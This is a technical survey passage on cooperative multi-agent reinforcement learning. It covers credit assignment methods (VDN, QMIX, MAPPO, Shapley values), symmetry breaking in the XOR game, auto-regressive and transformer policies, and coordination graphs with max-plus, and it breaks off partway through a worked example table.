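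Training applies the Q-learning update to the sum, using the team's reward. The same error updates every $Q_i$, but each $Q_i$ depends only on its own agent's history and action, so it can learn only the part of the reward that they predict. In the team of ten, the other pairs' value functions can account for those pairs' points, whereas an independent Q-learner has to fit the team's total with its own value function alone.

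After training, the agents no longer need the sum. If each takes the action with the highest $Q_i$, together they maximise $Q_{\text{tot}}$.

Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN in grid worlds with two agents that could see only a few squares. In Fetch, agents collected objects on one side of the map and carried them to the other, earning the team 3 points for a pick-up and 5 for a delivery. In Switch, agents had to reach opposite ends of a map, and if they met in a narrow corridor, one had to back out. In Checkers, apples were worth ten times as much when one particular agent ate them, so its teammate had to clear the way and leave the apples for it. Variations in corridor layout brought the total to seven tasks. They ran each method ten times on each task, with 50,000 episodes per run.

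Averaged over the tasks, every version of VDN that kept separate agents beat both independent and centralised learners. After training on Fetch, each agent's value function rose before that agent's own pick-ups and deliveries, although the environment gave no information about which agent had earned a reward.

With separate weights for each agent, VDN still produced a lazy agent in Fetch with one corridor. Sharing weights helped, because two agents with the same policy cannot settle into one active and one idle role unless their inputs differ. Adding an agent number to the input gave better results in Switch, where agents benefit from behaving differently. In Checkers, sharing weights caused problems because the two agents' rewards differed so much in size. The best remedy for laziness so depended on whether the task called for similar or different behaviour.

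Rashid and colleagues' QMIX replaces the sum with a more flexible function. A mixing network combines the individual values into $Q_{\text{tot}}$ under one condition:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

QMIX requires that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value, $Q_{\text{tot}}$. This is enough to ensure that the agents' individual best actions form the best joint action according to $Q_{\text{tot}}$. QMIX enforces the requirement by allowing only non-negative weights in the mixing network. Separate networks generate these weights from the full state, so the importance of each agent's value can change with the situation. During training, QMIX can find the best joint action by checking each agent's actions separately, which means checking 48 values for eight agents with six actions each. The mixing network is needed only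 during training.

Rashid and colleagues used a two-step game to show why flexibility matters. Agent 1's first action leads either to a game where every joint action earns 7, or to this one:

| | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 picks B** | 1 | 8 |

A sum of the agents' individual values cannot match all four numbers. The closest fit puts the best outcome at 6.5 instead of 8, so the VDN agents chose the safe game and got a reward of 7. The QMIX agents learned the correct values and got 8. Rashid and colleagues trained both with completely random exploration, so VDN's training data included the reward of 8 many times. QMIX also had the highest average win rate on SMAC, with five runs per battle.

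Neither method can represent the target game exactly, because each agent's better target depends on what the other chooses at the same moment.

### MAPPO's central critic

Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) has a central critic like COMA's, but the critic estimates only the value $V(s)$ of the state and does not evaluate joint actions. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, use it to reduce noise during training. An action's advantage depends on how far the rewards that followed exceeded the critic's estimate. The actor then maximises

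$$\min\bigl(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\bigr)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action that had a probability of 0.5 and turned out well brings no further gain once its probability reaches 0.6. Yu and colleagues recommend keeping $\epsilon$ below 0.2 and reusing each batch of data only a few times. They suspect that large policy changes make the environment less stable for teammates.

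A state value does not separate one agent's contribution from another's. The table compares the signals when all agents choose at random and the critics are accurate. The last column is for the team of ten and gives the signals for an agent when its pair splits correctly and the other four pairs collide.

| Signal to the agent | Both choose A | They split | Its pair splits, four other pairs collide |
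|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| COMA advantage | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| MAPPO advantage | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |

In the last case, the team was expected to earn 7.5 but earned 6, so MAPPO discourages a correct choice. Such errors average out over many episodes, but the agent needs more data to learn the same thing.

Even so, Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO did at least as well as QMIX in most SMAC battles. In a battle of 27 marines against 30, MAPPO won 94% of games and QMIX won 39%. Avalos and colleagues caution that the two methods are hard to compare, because MAPPO used different state information and separate settings for each battle. The critic's input also matters a great deal. Joining all agents' observations worked poorly in large teams, while combining the global state with details about the agent in question worked well. The results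 suggest that a large team can often perform well without precise individual credit if it has enough data and a good estimate of the situation.

Avalos and colleagues' own method combines a central state value with a separate advantage for each agent that depends only on that agent's history and action. It matched the best earlier methods in 11 SMAC battles, beat them in two and fell behind in one. In the two where it did best, one agent learned to lure the enemies away and sacrifice itself. The method won 40% of the games in one and 90% in the other, while QPLEX, a more elaborate form of value decomposition, hardly won any. A reward for each agent's own survival would have discouraged this strategy.

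### Shapley values

When two agents choose the same target, difference rewards give both of them nothing, although the team still earns a point. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the whole result. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time in random order. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount it adds on joining:

$$\Phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

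Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ agents, $C$ is a group that agent $i$ might join and $v(C)$ is what that group would earn. If both agents choose A, whichever joins first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. If they choose different options, each has a value of 1.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists the properties that single out the Shapley value: the shares add up to the total, an agent that contributes nothing receives nothing, and equal contributors receive equal shares. The last property makes the Shapley value fair, but it also means the value can't be used to decide which agent should yield when two agents have made the same choice with the same effect, because both must receive the same credit.

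The calculation is also hard to carry out. With ten agents, each could join 512 different groups, and the learner rarely knows what reward a partial team would have received. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes instability in earlier methods to the need to learn so many group values. Its method instead trains the credits directly to satisfy the defining properties.

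In *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) estimate Shapley values from a sample of groups of agents and combine them with the shared reward, which they compare to paying a basic salary plus a performance bonus. Their method did best on all 21 tasks, with five runs per task. The tasks included moving simulated robot bodies and coordinating two robot hands. In three tasks where they tested the parts separately, the combination did better than either the shared reward or the Shapley credit alone.

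These results cover overall performance in continuous movement and do not count conflicts. Ding and colleagues' theoretical guarantee does not cover duplicate choices either, because it assumes that an agent adds at least as much to a large group as to a small one. In the target game, an agent heading for A adds 1 if it is alone and nothing if its teammate is already heading there.

Recent work applies similar ideas to teams of language models. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) approximates the Shapley value by comparing the result with and without an agent. This takes less computation, but it is a difference reward, so when two agents choose the same target it gives each of them 0, while the Shapley value gives each 0.5. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (2026) also measures an agent's contribution by removing it. This often improved mathematical reasoning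 in a pair where one model thinks and the other solves, but the gains varied between models and datasets. Because these agents work in sequence, the experiment does not show whether such credit prevents conflicts between simultaneous choices.

### Redistributed rewards and credit from language models

In many tasks, the team receives a reward only at the end. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides this single number over both time steps and agents. It builds on potential-based shaping, which adds a bonus to each step:

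$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ (unrelated to the Shapley value above) measures how promising a state is. The bonuses largely cancel over an episode, so they can guide learning without changing which joint policies are equilibria. In the target game, "agent 1 to A, agent 2 to B" and the reverse both remain equilibria. Shaping may lead the agents to one of them sooner, but it does not rule out the other.

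Language models offer another source of individual feedback. Most research on credit assignment for language models concerns a single model's reasoning steps or actions. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counts only four multi-agent methods among 56. In *LangMARL*, Yao, Da and colleagues (2026) give each agent written feedback on its contribution and report that the agents learn from fewer attempts. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and uses a language model to design the reward program, so that researchers can measure and revise how the program divides credit.

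Lin and colleagues tested language-model feedback on the two-switch task. For each agent separately, a language model judged whether its latest action had helped the team. A small network learned a score $\sigma_i$ from these judgements, and the agent's reward was the change in its score:

$$r_i = \sigma_i(o_i') - \sigma_i(o_i)$$

where $o_i$ and $o_i'$ are descriptions of the situation from agent $i$'s viewpoint before and after the action. If the language model contradicts itself about two situations, their scores move closer together and the reward shrinks towards zero, which limits the damage from inconsistent answers.

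With judgements from GPT-4o, the agents reached the best possible return within 250,000 training steps, faster than with MAPPO, QMIX or VDN. Judgements from a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, did not produce a useful policy in this task. In a simulation where 80% of judgements were correct, asking each question four times was enough to reach the best return. These results come from only three runs per method, and QMIX and VDN improved after several hundred thousand more steps. Agents trained with a hand-written rule for judging actions also reached the best return, so the advantage came from frequent, individual feedback and did not depend on a language model.

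Lin and colleagues also had to address which agent takes which switch. If each agent waits to see where the other is heading, both can hesitate indefinitely. They therefore prompted the language model to assume that the teammate would take the best action for the team. This works when the agents' positions make one assignment better. If both agents are equally far from both switches, the two assignments are equally good, and the assumption does not determine which one the teammate will follow.

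## Why identical agents struggle to choose differently, and how choosing in turn helps

Two agents equally far from two switches have no reason to prefer one way of dividing the switches to the other, and better credit assignment does not give them a reason. The XOR game isolates this problem, because its two agents receive a reward of 1 only if they choose different actions. Fu and colleagues proved results about this game for value decomposition, a shared policy, and separate policies.

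### Value decomposition in the XOR game

Methods such as VDN and QMIX give each agent its own value function and combine these functions so that the agents' individual best actions form the best joint action. Fu and colleagues proved that no method with this property can represent the XOR rewards.

If agent 1 values action 1 above action 2, it takes action 1 in every joint action with the highest team value. The joint action in which agent 1 takes action 2 and agent 2 takes action 1 must therefore have a lower team value, although its true reward is also 1. The same argument works for any other preference of either agent. If neither agent has a preference, all their actions are best actions, so all four joint actions must have the same team value, which does not match the rewards either. Fu and colleagues also fitted VDN, QMIX and the more flexible QPLEX to the four rewards, and none reached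 zero error.

But a team can choose well even when its value estimates are wrong. The table shows the closest fit of VDN's sum to two kinds of training data. The data for the last column come from agents that already favour the joint action (1, 2) and each act at random 10% of the time.

| Joint action | True reward | Fit when all four are equally common | Fit when the agents favour (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
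| (1, 2) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.995 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.805 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.095 |

The first fit leaves every action tied. The second gives a badly wrong value for (2, 1), but greedy agents using it pick (1, 2) and earn 1 every time. Similarly, when Fu and colleagues trained the three methods with occasional random actions, each method learned a value close to 1 for one of the two solutions, while its other values could be far off. The theorem therefore concerns what these methods can represent and does not imply that they must fail at the XOR game.

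### One shared policy or two separate ones

Policy gradient methods do not need a correct value for each joint action, but parameter sharing limits them in a different way. If both agents follow the same policy and choose action 1 with probability $\alpha$, they choose differently with probability

$$2\alpha(1-\alpha) \le 0.5$$

The best identical agents can do is choose at random, with $\alpha = 0.5$. If they always take their preferred action, they collide every time.

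The limit is tighter in larger teams. If $n$ agents share the action probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, they succeed in the permutation game with probability $n!\,p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$. This is largest when all the probabilities are equal, which gives $n!/n^n$, the success rate of choosing uniformly at random. Four agents with a shared policy and identical inputs can therefore succeed at most 9.4% of the time, however long they train.

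Separate policies remove the limit. If agent 1 chooses action 1 with probability $p$ and agent 2 does so with probability $q$, the expected reward is

$$J = p(1-q) + (1-p)q = p + q - 2pq$$

This reaches 1 when one agent always takes action 1 and the other never does. Agents can also learn to do this. The gradient is $1-2q$ for agent 1 and $1-2p$ for agent 2, so both are zero when each agent picks either action with probability 0.5. But if chance moves them to $p = 0.51$ and $q = 0.49$, agent 1's gradient is positive and agent 2's is negative, and the two policies move further apart. In their proof, Fu and colleagues use the known result that, under mild assumptions, the noise in gradient learning carries learners away from such balanced points.

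Agents that share parameters cannot escape this way, because $p$ and $q$ must be equal. Random choice is then the best the team can do, so learning leads the agents to it and keeps them there.

### Telling the agents apart

The limit on shared policies applies only if the network receives the same input for both agents. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that a single network can represent the best policy for every agent if each agent's observation indicates which agent it is. In the XOR game, the network only has to learn that agent 1 takes action 1 and agent 2 takes action 2. Different positions can also distinguish the agents.

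In Bridge, a game Fu and colleagues designed, two agents must cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions. Each agent observes its own position, its goal and its teammate's position, but they transformed these observations so that both ends of the bridge look the same and positions don't help the agents choose differently. At each step, the agents receive a penalty proportional to their distance from their goals. The table gives average rewards over three runs.

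| Method | Reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| QPLEX | −1.48 | 1.30 |
| QMIX | −1.18 | 0.70 |
| Shared policy | −0.64 | 0.02 |
| Shared policy with agent number | −0.48 | 0.00 |
| Separate policies | −0.48 | 0.00 |
| Best possible | −0.48 | |

Adding an agent number was enough for the shared policy to reach the best possible result. The poor results of QMIX and QPLEX are harder to interpret. Fu and colleagues attribute them to the limits of value decomposition, but they describe adding agent numbers only to the policy gradient methods. If the QMIX agents shared a network and had no number, identical inputs would have led to identical greedy choices, which alone could have blocked the bridge.

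Fu and colleagues compared the three kinds of policy in ten StarCraft battles. Giving the shared policy each agent's number improved its win rate in nine of them, even though the agents' positions already differ. The table gives median win rates in percent over six runs for five of the harder battles.

| Battle | Shared | Shared with number | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 35.3 | 89.1 | 44.4 |
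| 10 marines against 11 | 86.5 | 96.9 | 78.4 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 79.9 | 88.3 | 11.4 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 42.3 | 84.4 | 37.8 |
| MMM2, a battle of mixed units | 92.3 | 90.6 | 13.0 |

Breaking the symmetry can't fully explain the improvement. Separate policies also allow the agents to differ, but they won only 44.4% of games with five marines. They have more weights to train, and each learns only from its own agent's experience. The shared network with a number lets the agents differ while pooling their data. Fu and colleagues also gave the number to the critic, so some of the improvement may come from better value estimates.

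With fewer agents, separate policies are more competitive. In six football scenarios, they won more often than the numbered shared policy in three and nearly as often in two. Fu and colleagues recommend always including agent-specific information in the input, and trying separate policies when the team is small.

An agent number may be enough in principle and still not work well in training. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, tested a repeated game that rewards agents for choosing different actions. The agents could see what everyone had chosen in earlier rounds. These are average rewards over ten runs:

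| Agents | Shared | Shared with number | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.64 |

Tessera and colleagues trace the problem to conflicting gradients. When two agents observe nearly the same thing but need to act differently, an update to the shared weights that improves one agent's choice worsens the other's. A network that received only the agent number had almost no such conflict and scored higher than one that received both the number and the observation. This is not a general solution, because most tasks require agents to observe something.

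HyperMARL instead feeds each agent's identity into a second network, which produces the weights of that agent's policy, so the identity and the observation enter through different networks. In a task where four agents had to take complementary roles, this method performed as well as separate policies, even though the agents still shared the second network.

Methods that make it easier for agents to differ, such as separate policies, may make it harder for them to agree. When Tessera and colleagues rewarded agents for choosing the same action, the plain shared policy scored 1.00 with 16 agents, while separate policies scored 0.07.

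### Choosing in turn

With numbers or separate policies, the agents usually settle on one fixed assignment. They can instead decide one after another within each time step. Each agent learns what the earlier ones have chosen, and once all have decided, they act at the same moment. The joint policy is then

$$\pi_1(a_1 \mid o_1)\;\times\;\pi_2(a_2 \mid o_2, a_1)\;\times\;\cdots\;\times\;\pi_n(a_n \mid o_n, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

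where $o_i$ is agent $i$'s observation. Researchers call such a policy auto-regressive, because each output becomes an input for the next one. Language models generate text in the same way, one word or part of a word at a time.

Suppose three agents have three targets, and each agent picks at random among the targets that are left. Agent 1 chooses each target with probability 1/3. Agent 2 then chooses each of the remaining two with probability 1/2, and agent 3 takes the last one. Each of the six good arrangements therefore has probability 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/6, and duplicates never occur. With $n$ agents, agent $i$ chooses each remaining target with probability $1/(n-i+1)$. (Fu and colleagues print $1/(n-i)$, which would mean dividing by zero for the last agent.)

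Independent policies can also avoid every duplicate, but only by fixing which action each agent takes. To rule out collisions, no two agents can have a possible action in common. With $n$ agents and $n$ actions, this leaves exactly one action for each agent. Fu and colleagues measure the difference by entropy, which is higher when choices are more varied. An optimal independent policy has an entropy of zero, while an auto-regressive one can reach $\log(n!)$. When they trained both kinds on the four-agent permutation game, the auto-regressive policy used all 24 arrangements without duplicates, and the independent policies settled on one.

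In this game, then, choosing in turn adds variety but earns no more than fixed roles. It can earn more where independent learners get stuck on a poor joint choice. In the climbing game, agents that choose at the same time avoid row 1, because a mismatched column loses the team 30 points. If the column agent sees the row before choosing, it can learn the best reply to each row. The row agent then finds that its rows are worth 11, 7 and 5, and picks the first.

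Distributed Q-learning produces the same ranking of rows by ignoring bad outcomes, so a lucky reward can make it overvalue a row. Agents that choose in turn can keep using ordinary averages. If the reward of 7 becomes 14 or 0 with equal probability, that reply still averages 7 for the column agent, and row 1 remains the best choice. The column agent must still explore its replies to row 1 enough to learn their values.

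Fu and colleagues also found an unusual form of teamwork in a StarCraft battle with two marines against one enemy. The marines stood still and took turns shooting. The enemy moves towards whoever attacks it, so it kept turning round and never reached either marine. None of the agents that Fu and colleagues trained with other policy gradient methods learned this tactic.

There is less evidence that choosing in turn leads to more wins. In a football scenario with three attackers, the auto-regressive policy won 92.7% of games, compared with 90.7% for the shared policy with agent numbers. Fu and colleagues also tested HAPPO, a method that updates the agents' policies one after another. Adding earlier agents' actions to its input raised the win rate in three of six football scenarios and lowered it in the other three. Standard deviations exceeded 35 percentage points in half of the scenarios.

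### The Multi-Agent Transformer

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem* (Wen, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), a learning method built around choosing in turn. MAT uses the transformer, the network design behind most language models, to generate the team's actions as a sequence.

The method rests on a theorem about advantages. For any order of the agents, the advantage of the joint action is a sum with one term per agent:

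$$A(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A^{i_m}(\mathbf{o}, a^{i_1}, \dots, a^{i_{m-1}}, a^{i_m})$$

Agent $i_m$ chooses in position $m$, and its term compares its action with what the team could expect after the earlier agents had chosen.

In the game where a team earns one point per distinct target, two agents choosing at random between targets A and B have an expected reward of 1.5. If agent 1 picks A, the expected reward is still 1.5, so its advantage is 0. Agent 2's advantage is then −0.5 if it also picks A, because the team earns only 1, and +0.5 if it picks B, because the team earns 2. COMA's credit signal would give both agents −0.5 when they pick the same target, so both would have the same reason to switch. When the agents choose in turn, only the later one has a reason to change its choice.

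The theorem also explains why choosing in turn keeps the search small. If each agent finds an action with a positive advantage given the earlier agents' choices, the joint action has a positive advantage too. So the agents can search their own actions one after another without listing the joint actions.

MAT consists of an encoder and a decoder. At each time step, the encoder takes in all the agents' observations, relates them to one another, and learns to estimate the team's expected return. The decoder starts with an arbitrary start symbol and produces the first agent's action, then takes that action as input to produce the second agent's, and so on. During training, the actions are already recorded, so the decoder can process all agents at once while a mask hides from each agent those that come after it. Training uses the same clipped objective as MAPPO. Every agent receives the same estimate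 of the joint advantage, so although the theorem justifies choosing in sequence, in practice the agents do not receive separate credit.

Wen and colleagues compared MAT with other methods in 15 StarCraft battles. They included MAT-Dec, a version of MAT that keeps the encoder but replaces the decoder with a decentralised policy for each agent. The table shows win rates in percent for six battles.

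| Battle | MAT | MAT-Dec | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 90.6 | 83.1 | 88.2 | 75.8 |
| 25 marines against 25 | 100.0 | 86.9 | 100.0 | 90.2 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 100.0 | 95.3 | 93.1 | 39.2 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 98.8 | 93.8 | 88.4 | 9.7 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 96.5 | 85.3 | 84.3 | 68.8 |
| MMM2 | 93.8 | 91.2 | 81.8 | 88.3 |

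MAT matched or beat every other method in all 15 battles, but its agents also have more information. Its decoder uses every agent's observations while the team is acting, whereas MAPPO's agents act on their own. MAT-Dec, which replaces the decoder with decentralised policies, loses both the shared observations and the sequence of choices, so comparing it with MAT doesn't isolate the effect of choosing in turn. In the first battle, MAPPO came within three points of MAT without sharing observations or choosing in turn.

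### Seeing only some of the earlier choices

In MAT, the last agent's choice can depend on all the other agents' choices. Ding, Tang and Jing (2025), in *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many of these dependencies a team can leave out. An action dependency graph has an arrow from agent $j$ to agent $i$ if agent $i$ sees $j$'s action before choosing. The arrows must not form a loop, because the agents in it would wait for one another forever.

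The answer depends on which agents need to coordinate. A coordination graph records this with an undirected edge between each pair whose joint choice has its own value. Number the agents in the order in which they choose. Let $N_d(i)$ be the agents whose actions agent $i$ sees, and let $N_c(i^{[+]})$ be the earlier agents that have an edge to agent $i$ or to any later agent. The condition is

$$N_d(i) = N_c(i^{[+]}) \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

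Each agent must see every earlier choice that still matters to it or to an agent that chooses later. If this condition holds and no agent can improve the result by changing how it responds to the choices it sees, the joint policy is the best possible.

Ding, Tang and Jing illustrate this with three agents in a line, where agent 2 coordinates with both neighbours. Each agent picks 0 or 1. The team earns 2 if all pick 0 and 1.2 if all pick 1. When the agents choose independently, they can get stuck at 1.2, because no agent gains by switching alone.

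Now suppose agent 2 sees agent 1's choice, agent 3 sees agent 2's, and each copies what it sees. If agent 1 switches to 0, the others follow and the team earns 2, so agent 1 has a reason to switch. These two arrows are enough, but some other pairs are not. If agent 2 sees both neighbours and the neighbours see nothing, agent 1's switch can change agent 2's choice but not agent 3's, so the team can remain at 1.2.

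The order in which agents choose determines how many arrows the condition requires. Suppose one central agent has to coordinate with nine others, who do not need to coordinate among themselves. If the central agent chooses first, the others only need to see its action, which takes nine arrows. If it chooses last, its neighbours' earlier choices all still matter, so each agent has to see every choice before its own, which takes 45 arrows. Finding the order with the fewest arrows is computationally hard in general, so Ding, Tang and Jing use a greedy rule to find a reasonable one.

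The guarantee assumes that all agents see the full state and that the coordination graph is correct. In small one-step games that met these assumptions, agents using either the sparse graph or the full one reached the best result, while agents that saw no earlier actions often failed to reach it. Each learning step took longer with the full graph.

Ding, Tang and Jing also tested tasks that didn't meet the assumptions, with ten runs each. In a simulated three-by-three grid of traffic lights, where each light saw only its own junction, seeing earlier actions sped up learning but improved performance only marginally. The StarCraft battle MMM2 had no obvious coordination graph, so they made one up. QMIX did better with the sparse graph than without it, but worse with the full graph. The researchers suggest that the full graph needs more training data. This result suggests that extra information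 about teammates' choices can slow learning enough to cancel its benefit.

### Action-Graph Policies

*Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, AGP, for coordinating agents that all choose at once, without seeing what the others pick. AGP builds a graph with one node for each action of each agent, whose features come from that agent's observation and the action. Attention layers then share information among all the nodes. Each agent averages over its own nodes to get a "coordination context", and takes the action with the highest Q-value given this context and its own observation.

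Gupta and colleagues motivate the method with teams in which exactly $K$ of $N$ agents must act, such as two of five drones that have to climb to relay a signal. If each agent acts with probability $p$, exactly $K$ of them do so with probability

$$\binom{N}{K} p^K (1-p)^{N-K}$$

When exactly two of five agents must act, the best shared probability of acting is $p = 0.4$, which succeeds only 34.56% of the time. This is the shared-policy limit from the XOR game, now with five agents. It applies only when every agent uses the same probability, although Gupta and colleagues present it as a limit on independent policies in general. If agents 1 and 2 always act and the other three never do, their policies are still independent, and the team succeeds every time.

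The formal proof that independent policies can fall short has a similar gap. It uses a game with a hidden state that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and both agents must choose the action that matches it. Independent agents succeed at most half the time, but Gupta and colleagues compare them with a joint policy that has access to the hidden state. Without that access, a joint policy also succeeds at most half the time.

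Their main experiment is a harder version of the drone problem. Each of six agents receives a private signal between 0 and 1, and the team succeeds only if the two agents with the highest signals act and the others don't. Fixed roles no longer help, because they pick the right pair only once in 15 attempts. According to the paper's summary, AGP succeeded 80–95% of the time on this kind of game, while other methods succeeded 10–25% of the time. In the detailed results for the basic version, AGP's success rate was 95.7%, and the other methods' rates were between 23.2% and 45.0%.

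AGP also had much more information. Its coordination context draws on all six agents' observations, so each agent can find out whether its own signal is among the two highest. That is enough to solve the task without considering the others' actions. Gupta and colleagues describe independent agents as acting on their own signals alone, and they give no indication that the independent learners, VDN or QMIX received their teammates' signals. The best of the other methods, a deep coordination graph with 45.0%, does let agents exchange messages.

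Gupta and colleagues also removed the links between different agents' nodes, and AGP's performance collapsed. But this change removed both the shared observations and the links between actions, so the result doesn't show which mattered. Giving QMIX all six signals would be a more informative test.

AGP achieved the highest final return in all six tasks with moving agents, but the same caveat applies. In one task, a speaker knows which landmark is the target and has to tell a listener. AGP can pass the speaker's observation directly to the listener through the coordination context.

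AGP may not solve the XOR game if both agents observe the same thing. Its node features depend only on the observation and the action, so both agents would get the same context and the same Q-values. To choose differently, they would still need an agent number, a random draw or some other difference between them.

### The costs of an order

Choosing in turn takes time, because a team of ten must make ten decisions in sequence at every time step, while independent agents can all decide at once. The agents must also communicate their choices reliably. If each agent needs every earlier choice, a team of ten depends on 45 pieces of information per step, and a lost message can leave a later agent unaware that a target is taken. Fu and colleagues note that their method assumes agents communicate their actions perfectly. They also found that auto-regressive policies learn more slowly than separate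 ones, particularly in games with many agents.

The order in which agents choose can also affect the result. *Sequence Pathfinder for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery in the Warehouse* (2025) proves that, in principle, the best achievable result is the same for every order, because probabilities can be multiplied out in any sequence. In practice, early choices restrict later ones. *Multi-Action Self-Improvement for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) describes a method that draws agent-task pairs one at a time and removes each chosen agent and task from the list. This guarantees that no two agents get the same task, but the outcome depends on which pair is drawn first.

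Choosing in turn makes it easier to avoid duplicate choices than to avoid poor assignments. For example, suppose agent 1 is one metre from target A and two metres from target B, while agent 2 is one metre from A and ten metres from B. If agent 1 chooses first and takes the nearer target, agent 2 has to travel ten metres. If agent 2 chooses first and takes A, neither agent travels more than two metres. Agent 1 could learn to leave A for agent 2 even when it chooses first, but it would have to anticipate agent 2's choice.

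Takayama and Fujita (2025), in *AOAD-MAT*, therefore let the network learn the order. After each action, their version of MAT also predicts which agent should choose next, although the designer still chooses the first agent. They report better results than with the original MAT in StarCraft and in simulated robot control. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) argues that any order is artificial and instead generates joint actions with a diffusion model, which doesn't need an order.

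Numbered agents can choose in numerical order, but identical agents without numbers must first agree on an order, which is the same kind of problem as choosing different targets. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, prove that such agents are exactly as likely to solve the permutation game as to agree on an order by sharing random bits. If ten agents each broadcast 16 random bits, all ten strings differ 99.9% of the time. The agents can then rank themselves by their strings and each take the action that matches its rank.

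Patil and colleagues built this idea into a network in which all agents share the same weights. At each time step, every agent draws a random number and broadcasts it. Each agent then ignores teammates with lower numbers, so the agent with the highest number considers only the tasks, while the one with the lowest takes every teammate into account. This requires a single round of communication, however large the team.

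The network solved the XOR game every time, while methods without the random ranking succeeded about half the time. It also solved the three-agent permutation game when trained on it directly, but failed after training with only two agents and three actions, so it had not learned a rule that works for any team size. When Patil and colleagues replaced the ranking with ordinary random noise inside the network in a simplified version of StarCraft, the win rate fell to zero. Randomness helped only when all the agents could see the same numbers and use them to rank themselves.

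## Coordination graphs: giving values to pairs of choices

When agents choose in turn, later agents avoid duplicates because they see what earlier ones have picked. A coordination graph instead accounts for duplicates in the value function. VDN adds up one value per agent, so it cannot represent that target A is worth less to one agent when another is heading there too. A coordination graph adds a value for each connected pair of agents, based on both agents' choices. The agents then exchange numbers to find the joint action with the highest total.

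Guestrin and colleagues introduced the idea in 2002. The value of a joint action is

$$Q(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i f_i(a_i \mid s) + \sum_{\{i,j\} \in E} f_{ij}(a_i, a_j \mid s)$$

The first sum contains each agent's utility, which depends only on its own action. The second contains a payoff for every edge in the set $E$, and each payoff depends on the actions of the two agents the edge connects. Without edges, the formula is the same as VDN's.

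For eight agents with six actions each, a graph that connects every pair has 48 utilities and 28 payoff tables of 36 entries. That makes 1,056 numbers per state, compared with 1.7 million for a table of joint actions.

Payoffs also solve the representation problem in the XOR game. If both utilities are 0 and the payoff is 1 for different actions and 0 for equal ones, the formula gives all four rewards exactly, which VDN and QMIX cannot do. With three agents in the permutation game, pairwise payoffs cannot match the rewards exactly, because the reward is 0 whether two agents collide or all three do. But a penalty for each colliding pair still ranks the arrangements without duplicates first, which is enough for greedy agents to choose one of them.

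### How the agents find the best joint action

An agent can't simply take the action with its highest utility, because the payoffs depend on its neighbours. Checking all joint actions would take too long. Instead, agents use an algorithm called max-plus, or max-sum, in which agent $i$ sends its neighbour $j$ one number for each action that $j$ could take:

$$\mu_{i \to j}(a_j) = \max_{a_i} \Bigl\{ f_i(a_i) + f_{ij}(a_i,a_j) + \sum_{k \neq j} \mu_{k \to i}(a_i) \Bigr\}$$

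The sum runs over agent $i$'s neighbours other than $j$, so that $j$ doesn't count its own information twice. The message gives the best result that agent $i$ and the agents connected to $j$ through it can contribute if $j$ takes action $a_j$. After several rounds, each agent adds the messages it has received to its own utilities and takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose agent 1 values target A at 3 and target B at 2, while agent 2 values A at 4 and B at 1. If both choose the same target, the team loses 5. Without messages, both agents choose A, and the team gets 3 + 4 − 5 = 2.

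Agent 1 works out its message to agent 2. If agent 2 takes A, agent 1 can contribute 3 − 5 = −2 by also taking A, or 2 by taking B, so the message for A is 2. If agent 2 takes B, agent 1 does best by taking A, so the message for B is 3. Agent 2's message to agent 1 is 1 for A and 4 for B.

| | Own utility | Message received | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1, target A** | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| **Agent 1, target B** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
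| **Agent 2, target A** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
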